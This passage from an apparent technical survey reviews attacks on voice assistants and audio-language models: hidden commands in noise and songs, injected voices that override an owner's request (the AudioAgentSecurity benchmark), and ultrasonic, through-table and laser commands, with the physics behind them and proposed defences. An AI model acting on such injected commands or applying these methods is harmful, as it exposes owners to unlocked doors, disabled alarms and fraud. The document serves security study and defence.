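The attack worked well on the wake word. The phones recognised the distorted version as often as the normal one, and only about a fifth of the workers' transcriptions showed that they had understood it. The attack failed on "Call 911", because people understood the distorted version better than the normal one. Carlini and colleagues had judged the distorted version unintelligible, but they already knew what it said. They suggest that Americans may be primed to recognise the phrase.

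Their other attack assumed full knowledge of the target, the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx. They worked backwards from its model of speech sounds and built a signal that contained as little of each sound as the recogniser would accept. The result resembled white noise. When they played one such command over a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone, Sphinx recognised it 82 times out of 100. Of 377 human transcriptions, only one had the right meaning, compared with 74 per cent for normal speech. The command took 32 hours to generate, and they had tuned it to one loudspeaker.

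Those workers knew they were listening for speech, could replay the clip and earned a bonus for each correct answer, so they probably understood more than a surprised owner would. Carlini and colleagues also tested whether people would recognise the noise as speech at all, by placing it between two ordinary spoken phrases. Only 24 per cent of workers tried to transcribe it. The others may still have noticed it, and a burst of white noise from a kitchen radio would be odd enough to make an owner look up.

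The features that made these commands hard to understand also made them easy for software to detect. A simple classifier caught 99.8 per cent of the commands made without knowledge of the recogniser's inner workings and wrongly rejected 0.2 per cent of normal ones. It caught only 69 per cent of the commands built for Sphinx, a type it had not seen in training. Asking the speaker to solve an audio puzzle was less promising, since Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of the puzzles from Google's reCaptcha.

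Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, wanted an attack that did not depend on any one model or loudspeaker. They used signal processing alone. A recogniser typically describes each frequency in a frame by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and then keeps only the magnitude:

magnitude = √(*a*² + *b*²)

The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have magnitude 5, so replacing one with the other changes the sound wave but not what the recogniser keeps. One of the four methods replaces pairs with random ones of the same magnitude. Another plays very short slices of the recording backwards, which also preserves the magnitudes within each slice but makes the sound jagged. A third adds high-pitched tones that the recogniser filters out, and the fourth speeds up the speech.

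The researchers tested these methods on 12 models, ten that transcribed speech and two that identified speakers. Every model still accepted at least one distorted version of each phrase they tried, such as "open the door", which is a 100 per cent success rate by phrase, not by attempt. They then played samples from a loudspeaker to a microphone one foot away and passed the recordings to seven of the speech recognisers, which transcribed 35 out of 39 correctly. One recogniser had failed on all its samples until the researchers chose less distorted ones. The speaker-identification models still attributed distorted recordings to the original speaker, so an attacker with a recording of the owner could make it hard to understand and still have it identified as the owner's voice.

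Abdullah and colleagues measured how well machines recognised their commands, but declined to run a listening study with people. They argued that online workers differ in age, first language and equipment, that a small study would yield only anecdotes, and that established research on hearing already explains why such sounds are hard to follow. But that research does not establish how many people would understand a particular recording. In the last step of their method, the attacker listens to about ten samples and picks the one that sounds worst, already knowing what it says. Carlini and colleagues also knew what the command was when they misjudged how well people would understand "call 911".

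Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Sphinx used statistical methods that neural networks have since replaced, and Abdullah and colleagues sent recordings to transcription software rather than complete assistants. When Wang, Yan and colleagues tested complete assistants in 2023, unintelligible commands mostly failed. The principle behind the attacks still holds, because people and machines use different parts of a sound.

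### Commands inside songs

An attacker can also play a sound that has an obvious, harmless explanation. Meaningless speech only partly fits this description. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) used invented syllables that resembled the sounds of a real command, so that people would hear nonsense but the assistant would recognise the command. Music is a better disguise because people expect to hear it from a radio.

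In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid 12 commands in 26 songs, including "Echo open the front door". They had full access to the open-source recogniser Kaldi and searched for the smallest change to each song that would make Kaldi recognise the command. When they gave Kaldi the altered files directly, it recognised every command. Songs played aloud needed larger changes to survive noise from the loudspeaker and the room. With three loudspeakers placed 1.5 metres from an iPhone that recorded the sound, Kaldi recognised 60 to 96 per cent of the words in two other commands. Yuan and colleagues call this the success rate, but it is not the share of commands that would have run.

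The changes needed for playing aloud were much larger. They measured the strength of the added sound by comparing its power with that of the song:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*song / *P*change)

For the front-door command in a file, the ratio of the song's power to that of the added sound was 17.2 decibels, so the added sound had about 2 per cent of the song's power. For the commands played aloud, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.7 decibels, or roughly 70 per cent, which is too much to fit the usual idea of a small perturbation.

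Yuan and colleagues asked 204 people whether they heard anything abnormal in the songs. Between 15 and 28 per cent did for the versions meant as files, depending on the style of music, and 65 per cent did for the versions meant to be played aloud. Nobody identified a word of any command, even after several hearings. On average, 40 per cent of participants blamed the noise on the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and only 2 per cent thought it came from the song itself. The commands therefore went undetected even when people noticed that something was wrong, because they had an innocent explanation for it.

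Yuan and colleagues also got iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese speech recogniser, to transcribe "open the door" from a YouTube video and a simulated radio broadcast. The command appeared as text on a phone, and no lock or voice assistant was involved.

### Speaking over the owner

In all these experiments, the attacker's command was the only request the device received. Liu and colleagues instead studied an attacker who plays sound while the user is talking to the assistant. Because the user has already started the assistant, a light or tone that shows it is listening arouses no suspicion. The user's voice interferes with the injected command but also helps to cover it.

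Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, pairs 200 harmless requests with 200 malicious ones in eight settings, including home control, banking and navigation. In one example, the user asks for more air conditioning in the living room while the injected voice says to turn off the burglar alarm. Liu and colleagues generated both voices with speech software, altered the malicious one in one of ten ways and overlaid the two. They gave the result to 11 models with access to simulated tools. They used another language model to help judge whose request each model had followed, which they caution can introduce bias. The table gives the attack success rates, rounded to whole numbers, and its last column is for the defence they propose.

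| Attack | Sound added to the user's speech | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro | Average with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Speech carried on ultrasound | 82% | 92% | 34% |
| High frequency | Speech moved to the edge of hearing or beyond | 71% | 87% | 2% |
| Pulse | Speech broken into pulses | 76% | 91% | 25% |
| Noise texture | Speech made to resemble background noise | 49% | 74% | 6% |
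| Spectral scramble | Speech with its frequencies rearranged | 33% | 66% | 2% |
| Spectral inversion | Speech with high and low frequencies swapped | 8% | 26% | 1% |
| Whisper | Whispered speech | 6% | 16% | 1% |
| Foreign language | Clear speech in another language | 72% | 91% | 29% |
| Dialect | Clear speech in a dialect | 56% | 71% | 19% |
| Speed | Speech at an unusual speed | 42% | 79% | 20% |

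The average success rate over all models and attacks was 49.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 69.1 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27 per cent. Ordinary speech in a foreign language succeeded more often than most of the distorted sounds. An owner who speaks only English might ignore a French voice from the television in the next room, while a multilingual model could understand it. Commands that began with a statement that the previous task was complete succeeded in 61 per cent of trials, three times as often as those that imitated the model's private reasoning.

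These attacks often disrupted the user's own request. The models carried it out in 76 per cent of trials on average without an attack, but in only 25 per cent with one. An owner who asked for a cooler room and heard that the alarm was now off would have good reason to suspect something. But Gemini 3 Pro still completed the user's request in 41 per cent of attacked trials, and it followed the attacker in 69.1 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100, so it must have done both in at least a tenth of the trials. In those trials, the owner got what they had asked for, and only the rest of the reply could have revealed the attack.

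#### What the inaudible samples measured

The high rates for the two inaudible attacks need to be considered separately because the benchmark gave the models digital files, with no microphone involved. In a room, imperfections in the microphone turn ultrasound into speech. Many audio models also take in 16,000 measurements a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8 kilohertz, whereas ultrasound starts at about 20 kilohertz. Correctly converting a file to that rate would remove the ultrasonic signal, leaving no command for the model to follow.

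Yet DolphinAttack had the highest average success rate of the ten attacks, at 82 per cent, so the models must have received intelligible speech in some form. Liu and colleagues may have simulated the microphone's effect before mixing the voices, or a conversion error may have produced the speech. They do not explain which. The 82 per cent therefore measures how often models follow a second voice once speech is in the file, not how often an inaudible sound gets through a microphone. A person who played the same file might hear the command. Without the two inaudible attacks, the average falls to about 43 per cent for all models and 64 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, so the main finding does not depend on them.

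The physical trials give better evidence on this point. Liu and colleagues played mixed audio to a device half a metre away and moved the source around it in steps. The average success rate fell from 69 per cent directly in front to 28 per cent at a right angle, although some combinations of model and attack still reached about 50 per cent there. Inaudible attacks weakened more with distance than attacks using speech that people could hear but not understand. Foreign-language commands succeeded in 10 of 12 cases on three further models at distances of two to five metres, but these were single cases and do not establish a rate.

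#### Noticing a sound and understanding it

Liu and colleagues also tested the attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in assistant, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while 20 volunteers used it. Each volunteer asked for the weather and a travel route in 30 trials, ten for each group of attacks, without knowing when or how an injection would happen. The researchers recorded separately whether people noticed anything odd in the sound and whether they understood the words.

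The inaudible attacks succeeded in about 60 per cent of trials, and participants rarely noticed or understood them. The tests used a real microphone, but the signal came from specialised laboratory equipment. Distorted commands such as the pulses often succeeded, but people tended to notice them. With dialects, foreign languages and unusual speeds, participants might notice a voice but fail to understand the command. A study that measured only understanding would have counted both of these groups as equally well hidden, although people are more likely to notice the pulses.

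The volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory, were between 20 and 40 years old and had passed a hearing test. They knew they were taking part in an experiment, which may have made them more alert than owners would be at home. The study measured whether they noticed odd sounds but not whether they noticed suspicious replies, so it does not show how many owners would realise what had happened when the assistant answered.

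#### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that checks for a second speaker. It splits the incoming sound into a main voice and a weaker one, and computes a vector for each, as speaker verification does. If the two vectors differ enough and the weaker voice contains meaningful words, it blocks the request. Users don't have to enrol, because the system compares the two voices with each other rather than with a stored voice.

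On the benchmark, this cut the average success rate from 49 to about 14 per cent. The false alarms depended on the surroundings. When Liu and colleagues added background sound to harmless requests, the defence blocked none of 200 in a station, three in a park, 28 in a cafeteria and 70, or 35 per cent, in a small meeting room where several people were talking. A busy family kitchen is probably more like the meeting room than the park. The system could ask the owner to confirm doubtful requests, but people would soon tire of confirming them at every meal.

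Liu and colleagues say that the method may miss an attacker who replays or clones the user's own voice, since the two voices would match. It also needs someone else to be speaking, so it has no second voice to compare if a burglar plays "unlock the front door" into an empty house.

### Whether more capable models are easier to command

Liu and colleagues describe a "capability paradox", in which models that perceive sound better may also follow injected commands more often. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93 per cent of normal requests and had the highest attack success rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite carried out 42 per cent and had the lowest. A model that fails at most clear requests will also fail at many injected ones, so a low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a model is secure.

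The pattern is weaker than it looks from these two models. Across all 11 models, the published rates for normal requests carried out and for successful attacks have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Without the two models that were worst at normal requests, the correlation falls to about 0.4. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is a clear exception to the pattern. It carried out 93.5 per cent of normal requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but the attacks on it succeeded only 45 per cent of the time.

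*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in five models. Models that scored higher on a test of following instructions were generally worse at resisting an attacker's spoken instructions, while models that scored higher on a safety test resisted every kind of attack better. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and only the attacker's instruction was spoken, while the user's question was given as text. Still, the result suggests that training can affect whether a capable model acts on spoken instructions.

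Developers have good reasons to make models better at hearing background speech. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants in group conversations, includes tasks in which the model must recover decisive facts that occur only in speech behind the main speaker and keep track of who said them. An attacker depends on the same ability, but a model could use overheard speech as information without obeying commands in it. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, treat ignoring irrelevant speech as a separate skill. The model must stay silent while the user is still talking, then answer without using the irrelevant speech.

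Telling a model to ignore other people has not worked well. Liu and colleagues found that warnings in the written instructions reduced the attacks less than separating the voices did. *Still Between Us?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, when told about the different speakers it would hear, could not reliably tell the voices apart and so tended to ignore whatever came second. This slightly improved its score for responding appropriately to interruptions but made its answers less helpful overall. In the kitchen, such a model might ignore a stranger's "unlock the front door", but also the owner's partner calling out to keep it locked.

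## Inaudible commands sent by ultrasound, through surfaces and by light

In the AudioAgentSecurity benchmark, the "inaudible" commands reached the models as digital files. In a real home, an attacker has to send a signal that people cannot hear but that a microphone turns into an intelligible command, such as "unlock the front door". Since 2017, researchers have done this with ultrasound in the air, vibrations in a tabletop and a laser. In every case the recogniser receives something close to ordinary speech, so the range of these attacks depends mainly on the physics of the signal and the microphone.

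### How ultrasound becomes speech

Let *x*(*t*) be the sound wave of the spoken command, scaled to run between −1 and 1. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of a steady tone above 20 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of a radio wave:

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m x*(*t*)) cos(*ωt*)

Here *ω* sets the frequency of the tone, and *m*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the speech varies the tone. All the frequencies in *s* lie close to the tone's ultrasonic frequency, so people hear nothing.

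An ideal microphone would output an exact copy of *s*. The filter behind it, which removes everything above the audible range, would then leave silence. But real microphones and their amplifiers are slightly non-linear, meaning that the output is not quite proportional to the input. A small squared term approximates the error:

output = *A s*(*t*) + *B s*(*t*)²

Since cos²(*ωt*) = ½ + ½ cos(2*ωt*), the square splits into two parts:

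*s*² = ½(1 + *m x*)² + ½(1 + *m x*)² cos(2*ωt*)

The second part is ultrasound at twice the original pitch. The filter removes it along with *A s*, and the first part remains:

½(1 + *m x*)² = ½ + *m x* + *m*²*x*²/2

The ½ is a constant and makes no sound. The middle term is the spoken command, which the filter cannot remove because it is now an ordinary low-frequency signal. The last term is a by-product the attacker does not want.

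Take a single tone of 400 hertz in place of speech, so that *x* = cos(2π·400*t*), and let *m* = 0.5. The middle term brings the tone back at a strength of 0.5. The residue is

0.125 cos²(2π·400*t*) = 0.0625 + 0.0625 cos(2π·800*t*)

which adds a second tone at 800 hertz, one-eighth as strong as the first. (The microphone multiplies all these strengths by *B*.) In general the ratio is *m*/4. An attacker can shrink the residue by lowering *m*, but this also weakens the command.

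Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, measured what a 400 hertz tone produced in a Nexus 7 tablet. They found the original tone, the predicted one at 800 hertz, and another at 1,200 hertz, which a squared term alone would not produce. At some ultrasonic frequencies, the extra tones were stronger than the original, and speech sent at those frequencies became too distorted for the recogniser.

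Speech differs from a steady tone because its loudness changes with every syllable. If the 400 hertz tone has a slowly changing loudness *a*(*t*), the residue becomes

*m*²*a*²/4 + (*m*²*a*²/4) cos(2π·800*t*)

The first term, which was the constant 0.0625 in the example, now rises and falls with the loudness of the voice, a few times a second. Human speech contains almost no energy at such low frequencies, so a detector can look for this slow variation. The tone at 800 hertz is less useful for detection, because natural voices are full of tones whose frequencies are multiples of one another.

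The squared term also keeps the range short. Doubling the attacker's distance halves the strength of the arriving ultrasound, which cuts the command inside the microphone to a quarter, while an ordinary spoken command would only drop to half. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs voices.

### Through the air

Zhang and colleagues tried their attack, DolphinAttack, on 16 kinds of device with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. They counted a command as successful only if the system got every word right. The table gives the greatest distances for some of the devices.

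| Device | Full command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 car | 10 cm | Not tested |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

The command for the Echo was "Open the back door". All the phones in the table except the Galaxy ran Siri, yet their ranges differ by a factor of more than forty. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the audio hardware, and two iPhones of the same model gave similar results. The Apple Watch recognised "Turn on airplane mode" every time in simulated office noise, but only 30 per cent of the time in simulated street noise. If a device verifies who says the wake word, the attacker also needs a voice that passes the check.

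Song and Mittal (2017) independently worked on the same idea in *Inaudible Voice Commands*. In a closed meeting room, their signal controlled an Android phone three metres away in 50 out of 50 attempts and an Amazon Echo two metres away in 40 out of 50. They attributed the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. Multiplying the power by 2.6 increased the range by only about 60 per cent for both devices, which suggests that doubling the range takes roughly four times the power.

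More power can also make the attack audible, because loudspeakers are non-linear too. When a loudspeaker plays strong ultrasound, its squared term produces a faint copy of the command in the air. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, say that Song and Mittal's attack reached three metres only by becoming partly audible. Song and Mittal had shown that their generated signal was above 20 kilohertz, but they did not report a test with listeners.

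Roy and colleagues reduced audible leakage by spreading the signal over many loudspeakers. No single loudspeaker carried enough of the signal to reproduce the voice, and the parts combined only inside the target's microphone. The researchers calculated that the remaining leakage was 5 to 10 decibels below what people can hear. In tests with 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to phones, the wake word worked half the time at an average of 7.3 metres. The greatest distances were about 8 metres for Siri on an iPhone 5S and 9 metres for a Samsung Galaxy S6. Complete commands had a slightly shorter range.

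Roy and colleagues' amplifier limited the attack's range, as did solid obstacles. The attack worked from outside a house with the windows open, but failed when the doors and windows were closed. They left open whether a more powerful signal would get through.

### What the residue gives away

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ultrasonic commands from normal recordings, mainly by differences between 500 and 1,000 hertz. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, seven of each kind. The test was so small that a detector that missed one attack in five would still catch all seven about 21 per cent of the time. The difference is also not universal, since a later team that sent commands through a table found no significant difference in that range.

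Roy and colleagues' detector had a firmer basis because they started from the squared term. They first tried measuring the total energy below 50 hertz, but fans, air conditioning and wind caused false alarms. They also tried comparing the sound at several microphones, since ultrasound fades faster than speech as it crosses a device, but they defeated this defence themselves by aiming two beams at the device from opposite sides.

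The final version combines three measurements:

- the energy below 50 hertz
- how closely that energy rises and falls with the strength of the voice's basic pitch
- whether the sound wave is lopsided. The residue contains *x*², which is never negative, so it pushes the wave towards one side, while normal speech is fairly balanced

An attacker can add low-frequency noise to hide the match with the voice, but this adds energy below 50 hertz, which makes the signal look more suspicious on the first measurement. Roy and colleagues made about 4,000 attempts to disguise attack signals, mostly with random noise but 500 with more careful distortions. Overall, the detector caught 98 per cent of attacks, and 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. Very loud background noise caused more false alarms but few missed attacks. The method needs only a software change and no training on each device. Roy and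 colleagues could not prove that it would withstand every disguise, and it works only when the hidden signal is a voice.

Roy and colleagues had tested their detector on Samsung Galaxy S6 phones and separate microphone chips. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *METAGUARDIAN*, tested it on newer devices, recording the same attack command 30 times on each. The detector's three measurements varied between devices by 17, 22 and 81 per cent. As a result, the method mistook the attack for genuine speech on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a Xiaomi 14. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and they merged the measurements into a single score, whereas Roy and colleagues had drawn a boundary in three dimensions. Still, a manufacturer would be wise to recalibrate the detector for each model of microphone.

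Other traces lie at the top of the audible range, which many audio-language models do not receive because their input stops at 8 kilohertz. The trace below 50 hertz could still reach such a model if the device does not filter out low rumble first, but the model may not treat it as a warning. The detectors of Zhang and colleagues and of Roy and colleagues are separate programs that analyse the recording. An assistant that sends sound straight to a language model would still need such a program, or specific training to recognise the trace.

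### Through a tabletop

Ultrasound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent it through tables from a small transmitter hidden underneath. The waves spread through the tabletop into the body of a phone lying on it, and the phone's microphone recovered the command. To confirm the route, the researchers blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape, which stopped DolphinAttack but not the attack through the table.

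SurfingAttack worked on 15 of 17 phones, including four iPhones and three generations of Google's Pixel. The exceptions were a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both with curved backs. Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on the Note 10+ and on a vulnerable Xiaomi phone, and the results did not change, so they concluded that the attack probably failed on the Note 10+ because of the phone's body.

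The range depended on the surface material. On a long strip of aluminium, commands always reached a Pixel about nine metres away, at the far end. Steel and glass tables carried commands for their whole length, which was less than a metre. On MDF (compressed wood fibre board), commands to two phones reached only 42 to 47 centimetres, and a third phone responded to the wake word but not to the full command. The attack failed on a plastic table.

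How much energy crosses from the table into the phone explains much of this. Each material has an acoustic impedance, a measure of how strongly it resists being set in motion by sound. If the impedances of the table and the device are *Z*t and *Z*d, the share of energy that gets across is

*T* = 4 *Z*t *Z*d / (*Z*t + *Z*d)²

When the two materials have equal acoustic impedance, *T* is 1 and all the sound energy crosses the boundary. When one impedance is ten times the other, *T* is 0.33, and at a hundred times it is 0.04. Yan and colleagues calculated that 94 to 100 per cent of the energy would pass from a glass table into a glass phone, but only 31 to 46 per cent from an MDF table.

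The formula also suggests that a badly matched layer between the device and the table would be a cheap defence. A two-layer tablecloth with a non-woven backing cut the success rate to zero, but the attack still succeeded 95 per cent of the time through a polyester tablecloth, 90 per cent through a hard plastic phone case and 75 per cent through three sheets of paper.

The assistant's spoken replies could reveal the attack, so Yan and colleagues also had the phone turn its own volume down and picked up the replies with a microphone under the table. At the lowest setting in a quiet laboratory, the replies faded into the background noise about 25 centimetres from the phone. In this way they obtained a login code from a text message and held a fraudulent phone call in a synthetic version of the owner's voice. Five volunteers who were not looking at their screens noticed nothing, but the sample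 was small and all five came from the same laboratory.

The Amazon Echo and Google Home did not respond, because too little energy reached their microphones. The owner's phone on the kitchen table would therefore be vulnerable even though the kitchen speaker was not, and the phone may control the same lock. The attacker must also have had access to the underside of the table beforehand, so a shared office or café is a more likely setting than a locked house.

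Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, tried to extend the range. Waves of different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, so parts of a command arrive at different times and the speech is distorted. The researchers approximated the speed as increasing with the square root of frequency, estimated the distance to the phone, and altered the command in advance so that travelling through the table would restore it. They also imitated the owner's voice using about five seconds of recorded speech.

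On six phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S6, a Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, the new attack had median success rates above 89 per cent for activating the assistant and above 82 per cent for getting it to carry out a command. SurfingAttack's median activation rate on the same phones was no more than 74 per cent. Across wood, glass, steel, plastic and MDF, the new attack worked at least half the time at distances of 113 to 158 centimetres, compared with 45 to 110 centimetres for SurfingAttack.

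These distances are not fully consistent with the earlier ones, since SurfingAttack failed on plastic in its original tests but worked on plastic when Liu and colleagues tested it. Different plastics, thicknesses and power levels could explain this, so the evidence for an improvement is stronger than the evidence for the exact distances. Thickness is a serious limit. Even at the higher of two power levels, success fell from 84 per cent through 10 millimetres of wood to about 33 per cent through 20, and many kitchen worktops are thicker than that. Liu and colleagues also trained the system on recordings from the same table materials they used in the tests, and they tested only phones.

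### A sound that spoils only the attack

A detector may raise the alarm after a hidden command has already opened a door, and switching off the microphone also stops the owner from giving voice commands. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that the phone continuously play a quiet, very high-pitched sound designed to make hidden wake words unrecognisable.

The defence uses the same squared term as the attack. Let the protective sound be *p*(*t*) cos(*ω*₂*t*). An ultrasonic attack contains a steady tone, cos(*ωt*), and when the two meet in the microphone the square includes their product:

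2 *p* cos(*ω*₂*t*) cos(*ωt*) = *p* cos((*ω* − *ω*₂)*t*) + *p* cos((*ω* + *ω*₂)*t*)

The filter removes the second part, but the first can fall within the frequency range of speech and overlap the hidden command. When the owner speaks normally, there is no ultrasonic tone to shift the protective sound down, so nearly all of it stays at high frequencies and does little harm.

At 50 centimetres, the protective sound blocked more than 98 per cent of attempts to wake the assistant with each of DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and Liu and colleagues' own attack. It also worked at the attack frequencies and delays they tried. When they played a normal wake phrase 100 times with the protection running, the assistant responded as usual.

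Going by the formula, the protection should weaken if the two pitches are far apart, because the shifted sound would land above the range of speech. Liu and colleagues saw no weakening at the frequencies they tested, but an independent test over a wider range would be useful. Their results also concern wake words, so they do not show what would happen if the assistant were already listening for a follow-up command.

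Children in the household may hear the protective sound, which is at 18 kilohertz. Zhang and colleagues had avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kilohertz in their attack for this reason. The phone must also play the sound continuously, though Liu and colleagues expect this to use little power because the loudspeaker is so close to the microphone.

### Ordinary loudspeakers and lasers

The attacks described so far need special equipment near the target. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) removes that requirement by using loudspeakers the victim already owns. Their page *What is NUIT?* describes a sound clip between 16 and 20 kilohertz that an attacker can deliver over the internet. When a phone or computer plays the clip, it can command the assistant on the same device or on another one nearby. The page lists Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana as targets,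 and their conference slides use "Hey Siri, open the door" as an example.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues considered tones just below 20 kilohertz but expected them to fail, because the tones would pass through the microphone's filter and distort the recovered speech. NUIT showed that an attack in this range was possible. According to Ning and colleagues, it succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time at 3.8 metres. Its main weakness is that the sound lies at the edge of hearing, so a child might hear whistling when an adult hears nothing.

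Light Commands, which Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues published in 2020, uses a laser instead of sound. The attacker shines it on the microphone and varies the beam to match the sound wave of a command. The microphone responds with an electrical signal, as if somebody had spoken. Liu and colleagues put the range at 110 metres, about fourteen times that of Roy and colleagues' ultrasound, but do not give a success rate for that distance. They list expensive equipment and the need for a clear line of sight as the attack's main limits.

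Light can also pass through a closed window, which stopped the ultrasound, so a smart speaker on the windowsill could be attacked from a building across the street. But anything opaque blocks light, so a household can protect the speaker by moving it out of view from outside.

### Keeping the signal away from the microphone

A filter protects against ultrasound only if it acts before the part of the circuit that squares the signal. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound, and cite the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their attack well, as an example. They also suggest an extra circuit that would detect the ultrasonic signal, work out the command it carries and subtract that command from the recording. Roy and colleagues note that a second microphone, sensitive to ultrasound, would make detection easy.

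These changes suit new products but do little for speakers already in use, because the microphone is usually sealed inside a chip that the owner cannot alter. Ning and colleagues designed MetaGuardian for such devices. It is a small piece of 3D-printed resin that fits over the microphone and needs no power or software. The resin forms acoustic metamaterials, structures whose shape determines which sounds pass through.

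Part of it consists of tiny cavities that absorb ultrasound. A cavity of depth *h* with a neck of radius *r* absorbs best near the frequency

*f* = *v* / (4(*h* + *r*))

where *v* is the speed of sound, 343 metres a second. To absorb 25 kilohertz, *h* + *r* must be about 3.4 millimetres. Each cavity normally covers only 1 or 2 kilohertz, so about 13 would be necessary for the whole range from 16 to 40 kilohertz. Ning and colleagues placed three cavities so close together that they affected one another and covered the range between them. In simulations, less than 15 per cent of the ultrasound got through.

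A second part, a coiled channel, strengthens sound between 2 and 4 kilohertz. Small perturbations hidden in audible sound often lie in that range, and the channel is meant to disrupt them while leaving enough of normal speech intact. The resin blocks light.

Ning and colleagues tested the cover on five phones and four smart speakers, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro, a HomePod mini and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. They made 30 attempts with each attack, using commands such as "Open the door". The cover stopped every attempt at the distances where earlier studies had reported success for DolphinAttack, Roy and colleagues' attack and NUIT, and more than 93 per cent at half a metre. It also stopped more than 97 per cent of attacks that used altered audible sound from ten centimetres away. All normal commands worked, both synthetic ones and those spoken by 20 volunteers.

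These rates may overstate how well the cover works. Ning and colleagues count every failed attack as a success for the cover, but they take the distances at which unprotected devices are vulnerable from earlier studies of other devices. Some of the nine devices might have resisted an attack at those distances without the cover. The measurements of ultrasound passing through the structure are more direct evidence that it works as a filter.

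The laser test is an even weaker test of a complete attack. Ning and colleagues shone a laser pointer at the cover from five angles and found that no light reached a sensor behind it. This confirms that the cover blocks the pointer's light from those angles, but they did not try to send a voice command to a device by laser.

They acknowledge that the covers can be bulky, heavy and unattractive, and that a smart speaker needs one over each microphone. Blocking ultrasound may also interfere with features that depend on it, such as gesture or proximity detection. The filter blocks a fixed range of frequencies and cannot adapt to an attack that changes frequency. It also offers no protection against electromagnetic interference, which can create a false signal in the wiring without any sound.

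### Newer devices and real-world use

Few people still use the devices in DolphinAttack's results table, but tests on newer phones give little sign that manufacturers have fixed the problem. Liu and colleagues succeeded with a Galaxy S24, and some of the ultrasonic attacks at half a metre worked even with MetaGuardian in place. In 2026, inaudible commands succeeded in about 60 per cent of trials on the Doubao phone. The attack equipment has also improved. Ning and colleagues cite a later version of DolphinAttack that worked every time at 19.8 metres, compared with less than two metres in 2017.

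The evidence is less clear for smart speakers. The early Echo was among the easiest devices to attack through the air, but the best evidence on recent speakers comes from Ning and colleagues, who reported how often their cover stopped an attack but not how often the same speakers carried out the commands without it. A household therefore cannot assume that a new speaker is safe, or that it responds at the distances published for an old one.

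All these results come from experiments in which researchers attacked their own devices or those of volunteers. None of the papers describes a burglary or fraud in which a criminal used ultrasound or a laser to command an assistant. Such crimes may have happened without appearing in the papers, since engineers testing an attack have no particular reason to collect police reports. Victims might not recognise the attack either, because the assistant's history would show a normal request to unlock the front door, which they might well blame on a visitor, a child or the television.

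## Activation without the owner's intent

Unauthorised triggering occurs when a device treats a sound as a request although nobody entitled to give it commands was addressing it. This breaks the third condition for command authenticity, that the speaker was addressing this device. Televisions, conversations, advertisements and the assistants' own loudspeakers can all set off voice assistants.

A voice assistant can be activated without its owner's intent by accident, as when a character in a drama says something close to the wake word. It can also be activated by a broadcaster who carelessly airs the real wake word, or by an attacker. The device can receive much the same sound in all three cases, but the defences differ. Nobody chooses the sound in an accident, so a manufacturer can hope to make such events rare. Most broadcasters mean no harm and will cooperate with a defence, whereas an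 attacker will look for a sound that gets past it.

### How often speakers wake by accident

Two large measurements date from 2020. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) placed 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and played 13 24-hour English-language samples from television series, news programmes and collections of recorded speech. Light sensors on the speakers' indicator lamps detected each activation. The team played every sample twice and replayed each suspected trigger ten more times. Two reviewers then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

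| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 197 | 1.6 |
| "Alexa" | 99 | 3.2 |
| "Computer" (Amazon) | 77 | 4.1 |
| "Amazon" | 57 | 5.5 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 7.3 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 16 | 19.5 |
| "Hey Siri" | 8 | 39 |

Many of the triggers nearly rhymed with the wake words. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "OK, cool" woke Google's speaker and "a city" woke Siri. A car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa, but six hours of recorded noise without speech or music did not wake any of the devices.

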